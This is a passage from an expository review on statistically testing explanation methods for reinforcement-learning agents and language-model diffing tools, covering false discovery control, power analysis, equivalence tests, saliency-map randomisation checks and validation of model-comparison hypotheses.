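The procedure reports the top four features. Position across the road misses its own limit, but the procedure still reports it because steering angle, one rank lower, is within its limit, and every feature ranked above steering angle is included. The method would report five features without any correction and only speed with the Bonferroni correction.

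If no feature of a control pair truly differs, any reported difference is false, so the false discovery rate is the chance that the method reports any difference. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps this chance at or below 5 per cent if the tests are independent or related in certain ways. A version that uses e-values, a different measure of evidence, does the same no matter how the tests depend on each other.

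Neither correction helps if chance in training produced a real difference in outcomes. A test that detects this difference is statistically correct, and the only mistake is using the template to describe the difference as a preference.

### Repeated episodes make p-values too small

The tests also assume that each pair of outcomes is an independent observation. Suppose the filter finds four distinct situations in which A ends up faster than B by 2, −1, 3 and 0 units. The mean difference is 1, t is about 1.1 and the p-value is 0.35. If the program records each situation 100 times in nearly identical episodes, the mean is still 1, but t rises to 12.6 and the p-value falls far below one in a billion. No correction for the number of features would make this result non-significant, although the data contain only four distinct situations.

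Removing the copies would fix the comparison between these two policies, but a claim about how a reward affects policies in general must also hold for policies trained from other seeds. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of image-generating models, uses a suitable calculation for this. It calculates the difference between two training set-ups for each of five seeds, averages the five differences, and divides their standard deviation by √5 to get the standard error. The sample size is the number of seeds, five, regardless of how many images the models generate.

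Using the correct unit doesn't prevent every false positive. *How Many Random Seeds?* compared an algorithm with itself, using five seeds in each group, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). The paper recommends measuring how often this happens by training 2N runs of one algorithm, splitting them at random into two groups, testing for a difference, and repeating the test with perhaps 1,000 different splits. With small groups, one popular test had a false-positive rate about twice its nominal 5 per cent.

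A tester could do the same with an explanation method by training many policies on one reward, repeatedly splitting them into random halves, and using the method to explain how the halves differ. However, all the splits reuse the same policies, so 1,000 splits are not 1,000 independent controls.

### Failing to find a difference is not evidence of sameness

A non-significant t-test can't establish that the policies in a control pair behave alike, because tests on small samples often miss real differences. *How Many Random Seeds?* compared two variants of an algorithm with five seeds each and got p = 0.1. A power calculation showed a 51 per cent chance of missing a difference as large as the one observed. With ten seeds each, the p-value was 0.0037.

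The number of runs needed to detect a difference Δ between two averages follows from a standard formula:

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

Here n is the number of runs per group and σ is the standard deviation between runs. The constants correspond to a significance level of 0.05 and an 80 per cent chance of detection. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that when σ is 5 percentage points, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per group, detecting 3 points takes 44 and detecting 2 points takes 99. Colas and colleagues recommend about 20 seeds per group when the difference equals one standard deviation. In their simulations, five seeds per group detected such a difference only about 27 per cent of the time.

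Experts in statistics also confuse failing to find a difference with showing that there is none. Mathieu and colleagues explain that their test is inconclusive if it reaches its maximum number of runs without finding a difference. Yet after running two algorithms 30 times each on a simulated hopping robot, they write that the two "perform equally".

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the policies truly differ by at least the margin for counting them as alike. The data must then rule out a difference that large in both directions. With a 5 per cent error rate in each direction, the policies count as alike if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

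The earlier example used a 0.3-unit margin for average speed. If the measured difference between two drivers is 0.1, the result depends on how many different starting positions the tester used (the figures are again invented).

| Starting positions | 90% interval for the difference | Ordinary t-test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.36 to 0.56 | No significant difference | Not shown to be alike |
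| 100 | −0.03 to 0.23 | No significant difference | Alike within the margin |
| 10,000 | 0.09 to 0.11 | Significant difference | Alike within the margin |

With ten starting positions, the data are too noisy for the t-test to detect a difference. With 10,000, it detects one that the tester had already decided was too small to matter. Starting positions are the right unit here because the question is about two particular drivers. The explanation method's error rate applies to future pairs, so estimating it requires testing more pairs, however many starting positions are used for each.

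Testers have to fix the margin before they see the results, since someone who has already seen a difference of 0.4 can easily decide that 0.5 is acceptable. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* also compares its models against stated margins, but it uses a non-inferiority test, which only checks whether one model is worse than another by more than the margin. That would suit checking that one driver is no less able than another, but for a control pair, differences in either direction matter.

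### A method that never reports anything passes every control

A method can unintentionally be set up so that it cannot detect any difference. Colas and colleagues examined a test that replaces scores with ranks before comparing them. With two seeds per algorithm, the test never found a significant difference in their simulations, whether or not a real one existed. Four scores can be ranked in so few ways that no ordering is rare enough to count as significant.

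The tester therefore has to report both the false positive rate and the detection rate, which is the share of positive comparisons in which the method finds the known difference. The driving method detected all three policies that had switched to merging in front. If these comparisons were independent, the exact lower bound on the detection rate would be 0.05^(1/3), or 37 per cent. But the comparisons shared one baseline policy, so the evidence is weaker than that.

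Positive comparisons should vary in difficulty, because easy ones can make a method look more sensitive than it is. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) compared two sets of runs of the same algorithm on Atari games after raising one set's scores by 0, 10 or 25 per cent. Using median scores, they needed 25 runs to establish the 25 per cent improvement and 100 to establish the 10 per cent one. Even with 100 runs, the comparison with no increase, which was a negative control, could show an apparent difference of 20 per cent.

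The acceptable false positive rate depends on how often the compared policies really differ in preference. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 pairs differ, and the method detects 60 per cent of them. With a false positive rate of 5 per cent, it gives 60 correct reports and 45 false ones, so 43 per cent of its reports are wrong. If eight control pairs produce no false positives, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 31 per cent, and at that rate 82 per cent of the reports would be wrong.

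### A study design for the merging task

A stronger version of the driving study could use the following sets of policies, with no policy appearing in more than one pair outside the pilot.

| Set | Policies to train | Pairs | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 40 | Any useful combination | Choosing thresholds and margins |
| Same-preference pairs | 186 | 93 | False positive rate |
| Training-time pairs | 93, each with a saved half-trained version | 93 | False positive rate |
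| Positive comparisons | 180 | 30 at each of three reward weights | Detection rate |

If each type of control has 93 pairs and at most one false positive, the upper bound on its false-positive rate is below 5 per cent. Each positive comparison pairs a cautious driver with a driver whose progress weight is 1, 2 or 4. Thirty pairs per weight give only a rough estimate of the method's detection rate. If it detected 24 of the 30, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 61 to 92 per cent.

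The study needs about 500 policies. Training each one for 100,000 steps, as in the driving study, takes 50 million steps in total, the same as five of the 5,900 PPO runs in Tanaka and Mahmood's experiment. A more realistic driving simulator could make each step much slower, but in this small task, compute is a poor reason to stop at eight pairs.

The work would proceed in this order:

1. Write down what counts as a false positive. For this method, it is any sentence attributing a preference to a policy in a control pair.
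2. Fix the list of random seeds, and keep every run on it, including those that fail. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends separate seeds for the agent and the environment, so that different agents can face the same starting positions.
3. Train the pilot policies and use them to choose the filter's thresholds and the margins for speed, crash rate and merging position. *How Many Random Seeds?* advises at least 20 pilot runs per algorithm to estimate the variation between runs, which here means 20 cautious drivers and 20 aggressive ones. The pilot policies play no further part.
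4. Train the other policies and measure their behaviour. Same-preference pairs have to pass the equivalence test, and the tester trains replacements for those that don't. A positive comparison counts only if the two drivers follow different strategies, which may rule out many pairs at a weight of 1.
5. Run the whole method on every pair, from collecting disagreements to writing the sentence, once with each policy in the lead. A sentence from either run on a control pair is a false positive.
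6. Run the control pairs again with the filter switched off, to test the later steps separately.

The published results should include both false positive rates with their upper bounds, and the detection rate at each reward weight. For every pair, they should also include the number of disagreements, how many failed each of the filter's conditions, the sentence if there was one, and the behavioural measurements. Pairs that failed the equivalence test should be included too, because a reader with a different margin might have kept them.

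## Do saliency maps depend on what the agent has learned?

Most kinds of saliency map do depend on what the agent has learned. When researchers replaced the learned weights of Atari-playing agents with random numbers, most kinds of map changed a great deal. But a map can pass this test and still explain the agent's behaviour poorly. In two games, maps of pure noise did as well on one measure of accuracy as the best method tested. A separate study found little support for three conclusions people might draw from such maps.

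The driving method describes how two policies differ. A saliency map describes a single decision by one agent, so there is no ready-made second agent to use as a control. The tester can create a control by erasing what the agent has learned.

### How hiding pixels produces a map

Many saliency methods for agents work by perturbation: they hide part of the screen and record how much the agent's output changes. Occlusion Sensitivity slides a small patch, often black, across the image. Every pixel λ under the patch gets the score

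S(λ) = 1 − q(I′)

where I′ is the image with the patch on it and q is the Q-value of the action the agent chose for the original image I. The 1 is the same for every patch, so the formula ranks pixels exactly as the drop q(I) − q(I′) would. Take Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and suppose the chosen action has a Q-value of 10. If covering the ball lowers it to 4 and covering an empty corner leaves it at 10, the drops are 6 and 0, so the ball appears bright and the corner dark.

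Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a method now known as Noise Sensitivity, which blurs a small circle and compares the outputs for all the actions:

S(λ) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here π(I) is the full list of outputs, which for a DQN agent are its Q-values. The formula squares the change in each output, adds up the squares and halves the sum. Suppose the Q-values are 10, 7 and 2, and the agent takes the first action. Blurring the ball lowers the first Q-value to 7, and blurring the displayed score lowers the second to 4. Both regions get a saliency of 4.5, although only the ball affected the value of the action the agent took. Occlusion Sensitivity's formula would give 3 for the ball and 0 for the displayed score.

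### What happens when the weights are random

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network, on the same photographs. Several of the maps looked very similar to the edge detector's output.

In the randomisation check, the tester first replaces the output layer's weights with random ones, makes a new saliency map and compares it with the original. The tester then randomises the next layer down as well, and continues until no learned weights remain. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. In the driving study's terms, the trained network and its randomised copy are a positive comparison.

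Guided Backpropagation traces the output back to the pixels but discards negative values on the way. It failed the test because its maps of photographs hardly changed no matter how many layers were random. Plain gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output, passed.

The result for a third method, Integrated Gradients, depended on how the maps were compared. After several blocks of layers had been randomised, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the correlation between the brightness of the old and new maps was still high. But the method also gives each pixel a sign, which shows whether it counts for or against the output, and randomisation scrambled these signs. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

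### Five methods on four Atari agents

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied the check to DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. Besides Occlusion Sensitivity and Noise Sensitivity, they tested three other methods:

- RISE covers the screen with thousands of random masks and averages the results.
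- LIME divides the screen into irregular patches called superpixels, deletes different combinations of them and fits a simple model to the agent's responses.
- SARFA looks for perturbations that affect the chosen action in particular.

They randomised the networks from the output layer downwards and compared the maps for 1,000 states of each game using three similarity measures. Spearman correlation compares how the maps rank the pixels. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch. The third measure, histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), compares the directions of edges. Pairs of maps filled with random numbers averaged below 0.04 on all three measures, so a high score indicates that two maps resemble each other.

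Most of the methods' maps clearly depended on the learned weights. Noise Sensitivity was an exception: its maps changed comparatively little when the weights of the output layer, which most directly influences the agent's choice of action, were randomised. Huber and colleagues tried to fix this in two ways. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference, but scoring only the chosen action, as Occlusion Sensitivity does, made the maps far more dependent on the output layer.

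Huber and colleagues blame the original formula for including every action, which is plausible. The output layer multiplies the activity of the layer below by its weights. If blurring the ball disturbs that lower layer ten times as much as blurring a wall, the Q-values as a group will probably also change more for the ball, whatever the weights are. Squaring the changes removes their signs, and adding them up across actions averages out much of the weights' remaining influence. For a single action, different weights can cancel or reverse the ball's effect.

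LIME had low similarity on two of the measures but very high similarity on HOG. The high score is probably an artefact of HOG. LIME uses the same superpixels for a given screen before and after randomisation and gives every pixel in a superpixel the same value, so the borders between superpixels produce the same hard edges in both maps. HOG detects those edges even when the superpixels' values have changed completely.

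Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem with SSIM in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. Randomising one detector produced a checkerboard pattern in some maps. The pattern's centre moved, but SSIM stayed high because the texture was similar. If either study had used only one similarity measure, a method could have failed the test for the wrong reason.

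### Random maps can score as well as real ones

Huber and colleagues also tested whether the brightest pixels in a saliency map were the ones that mattered to the agent. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly do this by removing the features an explanation marks as critical and measuring how much worse the agent performs. Huber and colleagues instead used an insertion metric. They started from a completely hidden screen, uncovered 84 pixels at a time in order of brightness in the map, brightest first, and recorded the agent's output for its original action. If the map is right, the output should rise early, giving a large area under the curve.

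They hid the screen with either black or random pixel values, and measured both the Q-value and the advantage. The Q-value partly reflects how good the situation is whatever the agent does, and the advantage is how much better the chosen action is than the state's overall value. For comparison, they ran everything with random maps. The table gives the average areas for the advantage when random pixel values hid the screen.

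| Game | Best of the methods in the main test | Random map | Best of two variants tried later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | −0.01 (RISE) | −0.22 | 1.12 (SARFA with blur) |
| Breakout | 0.85 (RISE) | −0.76 | 0.40 (Occlusion with grey) |
| Frostbite | 0.38 (Noise Sensitivity) | 0.40 | 0.73 (SARFA with blur) |
| Space Invaders | 0.87 (LIME) | 0.89 | 1.04 (Occlusion with grey) |

In Frostbite and Space Invaders, the random map beat every method in the main test, but only by 0.02. Scores varied so much from state to state, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 4.2 for the random maps, that I would call these results ties. Even a tie with random maps counts against the methods, because Huber and colleagues had tuned the methods' settings on this same metric.

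The later variants beat the random maps on some tests but did worse on others. In Ms. Pac-Man, Occlusion Sensitivity with black patches had a Q-value score of 3.08 when black hid the screen and 0.54 when random values did. With grey patches, the scores were 0.32 and 2.98. The random map scored 0.53 and 0.85, so it beat the black-patch version when random values hid the screen and the grey-patch version when black did. These maps appear to describe how an agent reacts to one kind of disturbance, and a user who wants to know what the agent relies on in general has no obvious reason to choose black over grey.

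### Objections to the randomisation check

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that the check rewards noise. One factor in the SSIM formula for two maps A and B is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within a patch, σ_AB is the covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.04 and C is 0.0009. A covariance of 0.02 gives 0.51. Two unrelated noise maps have an expected covariance of zero, which gives 0.01, close to a perfect result. A method could therefore improve its score by adding noise to its maps. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy already, and *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomising the weights may make them noisier still.

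A tester can catch random maps by making two maps of the same unchanged agent in the same state, because the maps will differ when they should be identical. This test wouldn't catch noisy gradients, which are the same each time, but comparing maps from two checkpoints a few updates apart might.

Binder and colleagues' other objection is that a good map should sometimes stay similar after randomisation. If the lower layers ignore part of the image, such as a stretch of plain grass, random layers on top can't make the network respond to it. Strongly active units also tend to dominate whatever the weights above them. If two equally large groups of units have random weights, one group is ten times as active as the other, and the active group's total contribution is positive, then by their theorem the weaker group has about a 3 per cent chance of matching it. Some networks also have skip connections,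 which carry signals around a layer. When they randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

They still accept the check as a yes-or-no test of whether randomisation affects a map at all, but they reject using it to rank methods that pass. On this view, the Atari result doesn't prove that the original Noise Sensitivity is worse than its repaired version. The better argument for the repair is that a map meant to explain the chosen action shouldn't mix in the values of all the other actions.

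Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result depends on the task. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing else of interest, so even a random network may respond mostly to the digit, and similar maps would then not show a flaw in the method. They designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to different parts of the image than a random one. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original check, highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one.

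Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation has to depend on the model, but they worry that once the tasks are fair, methods may pass the check too easily for it to distinguish between them. Their result does show that Guided Backpropagation doesn't ignore the network altogether. This is less useful to someone with an ordinary photograph of one bird, because a map that looks the same for a trained and a random network can't help them decide whether the network has learned anything. Atari screens contain many objects that matter to different degrees, so the objection probably applies less to the study by Huber and colleagues.

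Researchers still use the check, usually alongside others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of an image classifier barely changed the maps produced by SplitLRP, with a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a Spearman correlation of about 1.00. Binder and colleagues' argument explains why some similarity should remain, but it does not easily explain a nearly unchanged ranking of the pixels.

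Other recent studies avoid part of the problem by randomising more than the top of the network. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomised every weight and compared maps for 100 photographs. The regions selected before and after randomisation shared only about 4 per cent of their combined area. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomised layers from the top down, from the bottom up and one at a time, and found low correlations in all three cases. Starting at the bottom destroys the strongly active features that would otherwise survive. None of these studies involved reinforcement learning agents.

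### Testing what people read off the maps

Even an accurate map needs someone to interpret it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of this kind. They used versions of Breakout and Amidar (a maze game similar to Pac-Man) that let an experimenter move objects or change the score directly. The resulting game screen is complete, whereas a saliency method would leave a blurred or blackened patch. They trained agents with the A2C algorithm and made three types of saliency map for each changed situation.

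In Breakout, the hypothesis was that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, gaps in the brick wall that let the ball reach the top. The tunnel was bright on the saliency map. If the agent recognised tunnels wherever they were, the bright spot should have followed the tunnel when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern. This is evidence against the claim that the agent recognises tunnels in general, but the agent may still have learned to use a tunnel in the place where it usually made one.

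In saliency maps of Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure, which might mean that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display by resetting the score to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. Across 50 samples per condition, the agent earned different amounts of reward, mostly because it died early in some conditions, but the brightness of the score followed nearly the same course throughout. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

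So the map correctly showed that the score mattered, but it showed almost nothing about when changing the score would do harm. A score counting down from 3,000 never occurs in normal play, so the agent's failures there may reveal more about how it reacts to strange screens than about how it normally plays.

The last hypothesis was that enemies became brighter on the saliency map as they approached the player, because the agent had learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and brightness was weak for all five enemies, and its direction varied. When Atrey and colleagues deliberately moved the enemies, every correlation was between -0.07 and 0.07. The measurements did not show the pattern that had seemed clear to people watching the game.

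### Can viewers spot an agent that cheats?

Greydanus and colleagues got a more encouraging result by comparing agents with a known difference. They trained networks to imitate an expert player and added a few "hint pixels" to the top of the screen. The hints indicated the expert's most likely action for one set of agents and were random for the control agents. Both kinds played at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching, but the saliency maps showed the difference clearly in all three games.

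This pair is a positive comparison, and Noise Sensitivity passed it despite its weakness at the output layer. The two results are compatible because a network that relies on the hints has to pick them up in its lower layers, and the method can detect this even if it is poor at connecting the hints to a particular action.

Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The students judged which agent had the more robust strategy.

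| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that relied on hints | 15 (48.4%) | 8 (25.8%) |
| Control agent (correct) | 11 (35.5%) | 18 (58.1%) |
| Can't tell | 5 (16.1%) | 5 (16.1%) |

The maps probably helped, but the evidence is modest. Thirteen of the 31 students still didn't give the correct answer. Everyone also saw the plain videos first, so some students may have changed their minds because the researchers asked again after showing them something new. The paper reports only totals, not how many students switched in each direction. If seven switched to the control agent and none switched away, an exact test gives p = 0.016. If nine switched to it and two switched away, the test gives p = 0.065.

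A better-controlled version would show maps from a randomised network to a second group. It could also include a pair of equally robust agents, a control that Amitai and Amir's Frogger study also lacked.

### Comparing attention across many agents

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) is closer in design to the driving study. The researchers add up the saliency map's brightness on each object over a fixed set of screens, which gives a profile of how much the agent's output depends on objects such as the ball and the paddle. Because the screens stay the same during training, any change in the profile must come from the weights.

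In Breakout, DQN agents and those trained with a related algorithm ended up with about 60 per cent of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for two other algorithms. Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The agents with high attention to the bricks lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the others performed as before. Recolouring the score display and a wall, which altered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This second test is a negative control for the first, because it rules out the possibility that any change of colour would have reduced the agents' reward.

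The researchers also trained agents on two versions of Pong with a second ball, which earned a reward in only one version. With 50 agents per version, profiles were much more alike within a version than between versions. The separation score was 0.97, where 0 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. In a separate test with 20 agents per version, the agents interacted most with the ball that had received the most attention, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours.

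Here, the same-preference pairs are pairs of agents trained on the same reward, and there are far more of them than in the driving study. But the separation score uses only the ranking of the differences. It shows that two agents with the same reward usually differ less than two with different rewards. Two agents with the same reward could still differ enough that a method that describes every difference in words would report a preference.

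## Do tools that compare language models report differences that are not there?

Some do, especially tools that generalise from a few responses and never test the result on new ones. Testing on new responses removes most of these false reports but can't show why two models differ. The control pairs that would help explain this are still rare in this field.

Model diffing is the search for differences between two language models, usually the same model before and after a change in training. A tool compares the two models' responses or internal activity and reports how they differ. A claim such as "the new model is more willing to deceive" has the same role as "A prefers speed" in the driving study, and a developer may delay a release because of it.

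### From matched prompts to a tested claim

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, present a tool that works from responses alone:

1. Sort a collection of prompts into contexts, each covering one topic, and have both models answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings.
2. Split each context's prompts into two parts. Show a language model 20 responses per model from the first part, and ask it to describe the difference in at most 100 words. This gives one hypothesis per context.
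3. Give a second language model the hypothesis and a single response from the other part, without revealing which model wrote it. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of model 1.
4. Test whether model 1's responses score higher than model 2's, and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to all the hypotheses from one prompt collection, with a target false discovery rate of 5 per cent.
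5. Have a language model summarise the surviving hypotheses as a list of themes.

The strength of a hypothesis is its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen response from model 1 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen response from model 2. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Blind scoring is the main protection against invented differences. If two models answer in the same way, no scorer can separate their held-out responses, however persuasive the hypothesis is, and the AUC differs from 0.5 only by chance. The test also rejects hypotheses that get the direction of a real difference wrong, as some did for questions about common misconceptions. A poor scorer can still miss a real difference.

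### Finding a difference planted in advance

For a positive comparison, Pope and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite against the same model instructed to answer like someone with a particular trait. They used 36 traits, from an interest in music to the belief that life has no meaning. For each trait, the tool saw prompts about all 36, but the results below leave out the prompts about the planted trait itself. The researchers repeated the test four times.

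On average, 34.6 of the other 35 contexts produced a hypothesis that passed. A separate language model then judged whether each hypothesis described the planted trait. At least one did in every run, but this is a lenient standard, because a judge that wrongly accepted 5 per cent of hypotheses would accept at least one of 35 about 83 per cent of the time. On average, 65 per cent of contexts led to the right trait, which is much stronger evidence. The rate ranged from 88 per cent for a desire to influence the world to 10 per cent for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed even when told to.

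The other third of the hypotheses passed the statistical test without naming the planted trait. Pope and colleagues explain that these hypotheses usually describe related but less specific traits. Some may result from instructing the model to speak as if the opinions were its own, because the unmodified model often answers that, as an AI, it has no opinions. The hypothesis "Model 2 talks like a person with opinions" would therefore pass for almost any planted trait. A better comparison would give both models this instruction but name a trait for only one.

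### Three modified models

Pope and colleagues then examined three real changes to language models. Reasoning distillation trained a Llama model on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Knowledge editing rewrote ten facts directly in another Llama model's weights. Unlearning trained a third model to forget Harry Potter.

The prompts came from Persona (statements about traits and values), BOLD (the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences), and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs.

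| Change | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.67 |

The results for knowledge editing are partly convincing because they match two of the edits, which the prompt for writing hypotheses doesn't mention. The edited model kept bringing up politics in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, whatever the prompt was about. Two of the ten edits had changed where someone lived when they died, one to Tirana, the Albanian capital, and the other to Tajikistan, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

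The results for reasoning distillation show that a tool can correctly detect a difference in the responses and still mislead its user. The distilled model could write up to 196 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning before each answer, and the researchers then removed this reasoning. But some of it apparently stayed in the responses, because one hypothesis that passed mentions a marker that ends a reasoning passage. The reported habit of thinking step by step may come partly from the 196-token limit, and a user who raised the limit might see less step-by-step thinking in the answers.

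### What the zero supports

Pope and colleagues conclude that their tool does not report differences that are not there. Their evidence is that no hypothesis passed in any of the three runs for unlearning with Persona prompts. The average AUC was 0.50, and each hypothesis had 400 scored responses, more than for either of the other changes. A large difference in how the models discuss traits and values is therefore unlikely. A small one is still possible, because with 400 responses an isolated difference needs an AUC of about 0.6 to pass.

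However, the original and unlearned models are not a control pair, because training had changed the weights and nobody knew beforehand whether it had also changed how the model talks about values. A simpler measure suggests that it had in at least one respect, since the probability that the model would agree with utilitarian statements fell by about 9 percentage points. The tool found no difference there that passed.

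In the driving study, speed and merging position supported the zero result at a progress weight of 1. Here, the independent measure indicates a change in at least one trait, so the tool may have missed a real change. Even if the two models had been a true control pair, a clean result from one pair is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 95 per cent.

Pope and colleagues report no comparison of a model with itself. At about 9 cents per hypothesis, the API fees for all 135 Persona contexts would be about $12, so cost can't be the reason. Blind scoring is a good reason to expect the tool to pass this test, but running it would check that the software applies the blinding correctly. It could also reveal other faults, such as the two copies of the model running with different settings.

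A self-comparison would not catch errors inside a hypothesis that passes. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that hypotheses often combine several differences and that passing doesn't make every clause accurate. For example, if a hypothesis describes model 2 as briefer, ruder and more religious, but model 2 is only briefer, the scorer may still recognise its responses and the whole hypothesis would pass.

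The list of themes is the part most users would read, but it has no statistical test of its own. The controls likewise did not test the sentence at the end of the driving method. One check would be to give the summariser all the hypotheses from a self-comparison, including those that failed, and see whether it turns chance differences into a coherent account of how a model has changed.

The results also depend on the scorer. The ten hypotheses about unlearning that passed with BOLD prompts describe vaguer, less complete and less accurate answers. When Pope and colleagues repeated the whole analysis with two other scorers, only about one hypothesis passed with one scorer and about two with the other, across all three prompt collections. The original scorer may be better at detecting weak differences, but a developer using one of the others would have concluded that unlearning had almost no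 side effects.

### Patterns that disappear on a second look

Many tools have no statistical test. Madras and colleagues studied several that look for patterns in a single model's behaviour, such as drawing cats of one colour too often or writing longer recipes in French than in English. One method prompts the model to describe its own behaviour. Another uses an investigator agent that generates its own queries and keeps a research log. In each case, a language model selects which patterns to report.

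The researchers then tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries. The estimated false discovery rates ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95, so even for the best of these methods, about four in ten reported patterns were false.

A real pattern can fail to reappear if its effect is too weak for 100 queries to detect. Madras and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the Storey estimator, which uses all the p-values together. The p-value of a false pattern is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of false patterns should have p-values above 0.5. If 30 of 100 reported patterns have p-values above 0.5, for instance, about 60 of the 100 are probably false.

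They then added a filter based on e-values. An e-value is a number that can't be negative and averages at most 1 if the pattern is absent. It works like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the pattern is real. If it isn't, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, so a large fortune is evidence that it is. One formula for converting a p-value is

E = κ p^(κ−1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses beforehand. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5. E-values from successive batches of queries can be multiplied, so three such batches give 125.

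The filter sorts the patterns by e-value and finds the largest k for which

E_k ≥ K / (αk)

where E_k is the k-th largest e-value, K is the maximum number of patterns the tester planned to examine and α is the target false discovery rate. It then reports the top k. With K = 100 and α = 0.1, a single pattern needs an e-value of 1,000, but ten patterns can pass together if each reaches 100.

The filter lowered false discovery rates to around the target of 0.1. With the same total number of queries, it also reduced true discoveries by 36 per cent on average. Half the queries now went to testing, and the threshold had to allow for the maximum number of patterns even if the search examined far fewer.

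DISCO, a method that Madras and colleagues propose, removes this second drawback by using the number of patterns it actually tested. If it tested 40 instead of the planned 100, ten patterns could pass with e-values of about 40 each. This is risky because the number tested may depend on luck, for example if an agent stops searching after a few promising results. In its basic form, DISCO therefore gives the part of the system that chooses what to test next only a rough range for each e-value, not the model's responses. It also stops testing a pattern once the evidence passes a fixed limit or after a set number of rounds, and adjusts the final threshold to allow for the remaining risk. In the experiments, it made more true discoveries than comparable methods with the same target.

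None of this requires control pairs, because the claims are about how often something happens, which anyone can measure again with new queries. Claims about preference still need control pairs, since no one can tell from new driving episodes whether a difference between two drivers came from the reward or from chance in training.

Testing on fresh queries also doesn't show whether a pattern holds for other kinds of prompt. Madras and colleagues warn that a pattern may hold only for queries written the way their system writes them.

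### Using a judge to check a comparison

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two tools that need only the models' responses. One asks a language model to list the differences between each pair of responses, then groups similar differences and summarises each group. The other passes the responses through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, and looks for features that are active more often in one model's responses.

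Both tools generate hypotheses from 1,000 real user prompts. A language model then judges each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, deciding whether the behaviour is stronger in model A's response, stronger in model B's or absent from both. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears. Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names. A third reported measure, the share of hypotheses that the judge accepts on the original prompts, shows only whether a hypothesis fits the data it came from.

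Reporting frequency and accuracy separately prevents a rare but reliable difference from looking weak. One model had learned to give risky financial advice. The hypothesis that its advice was harmful applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts, a frequency of 3.4 per cent, but its accuracy on those prompts was 100 per cent. A judge guessing between the models would be right all 17 times only about once in 131,000 attempts.

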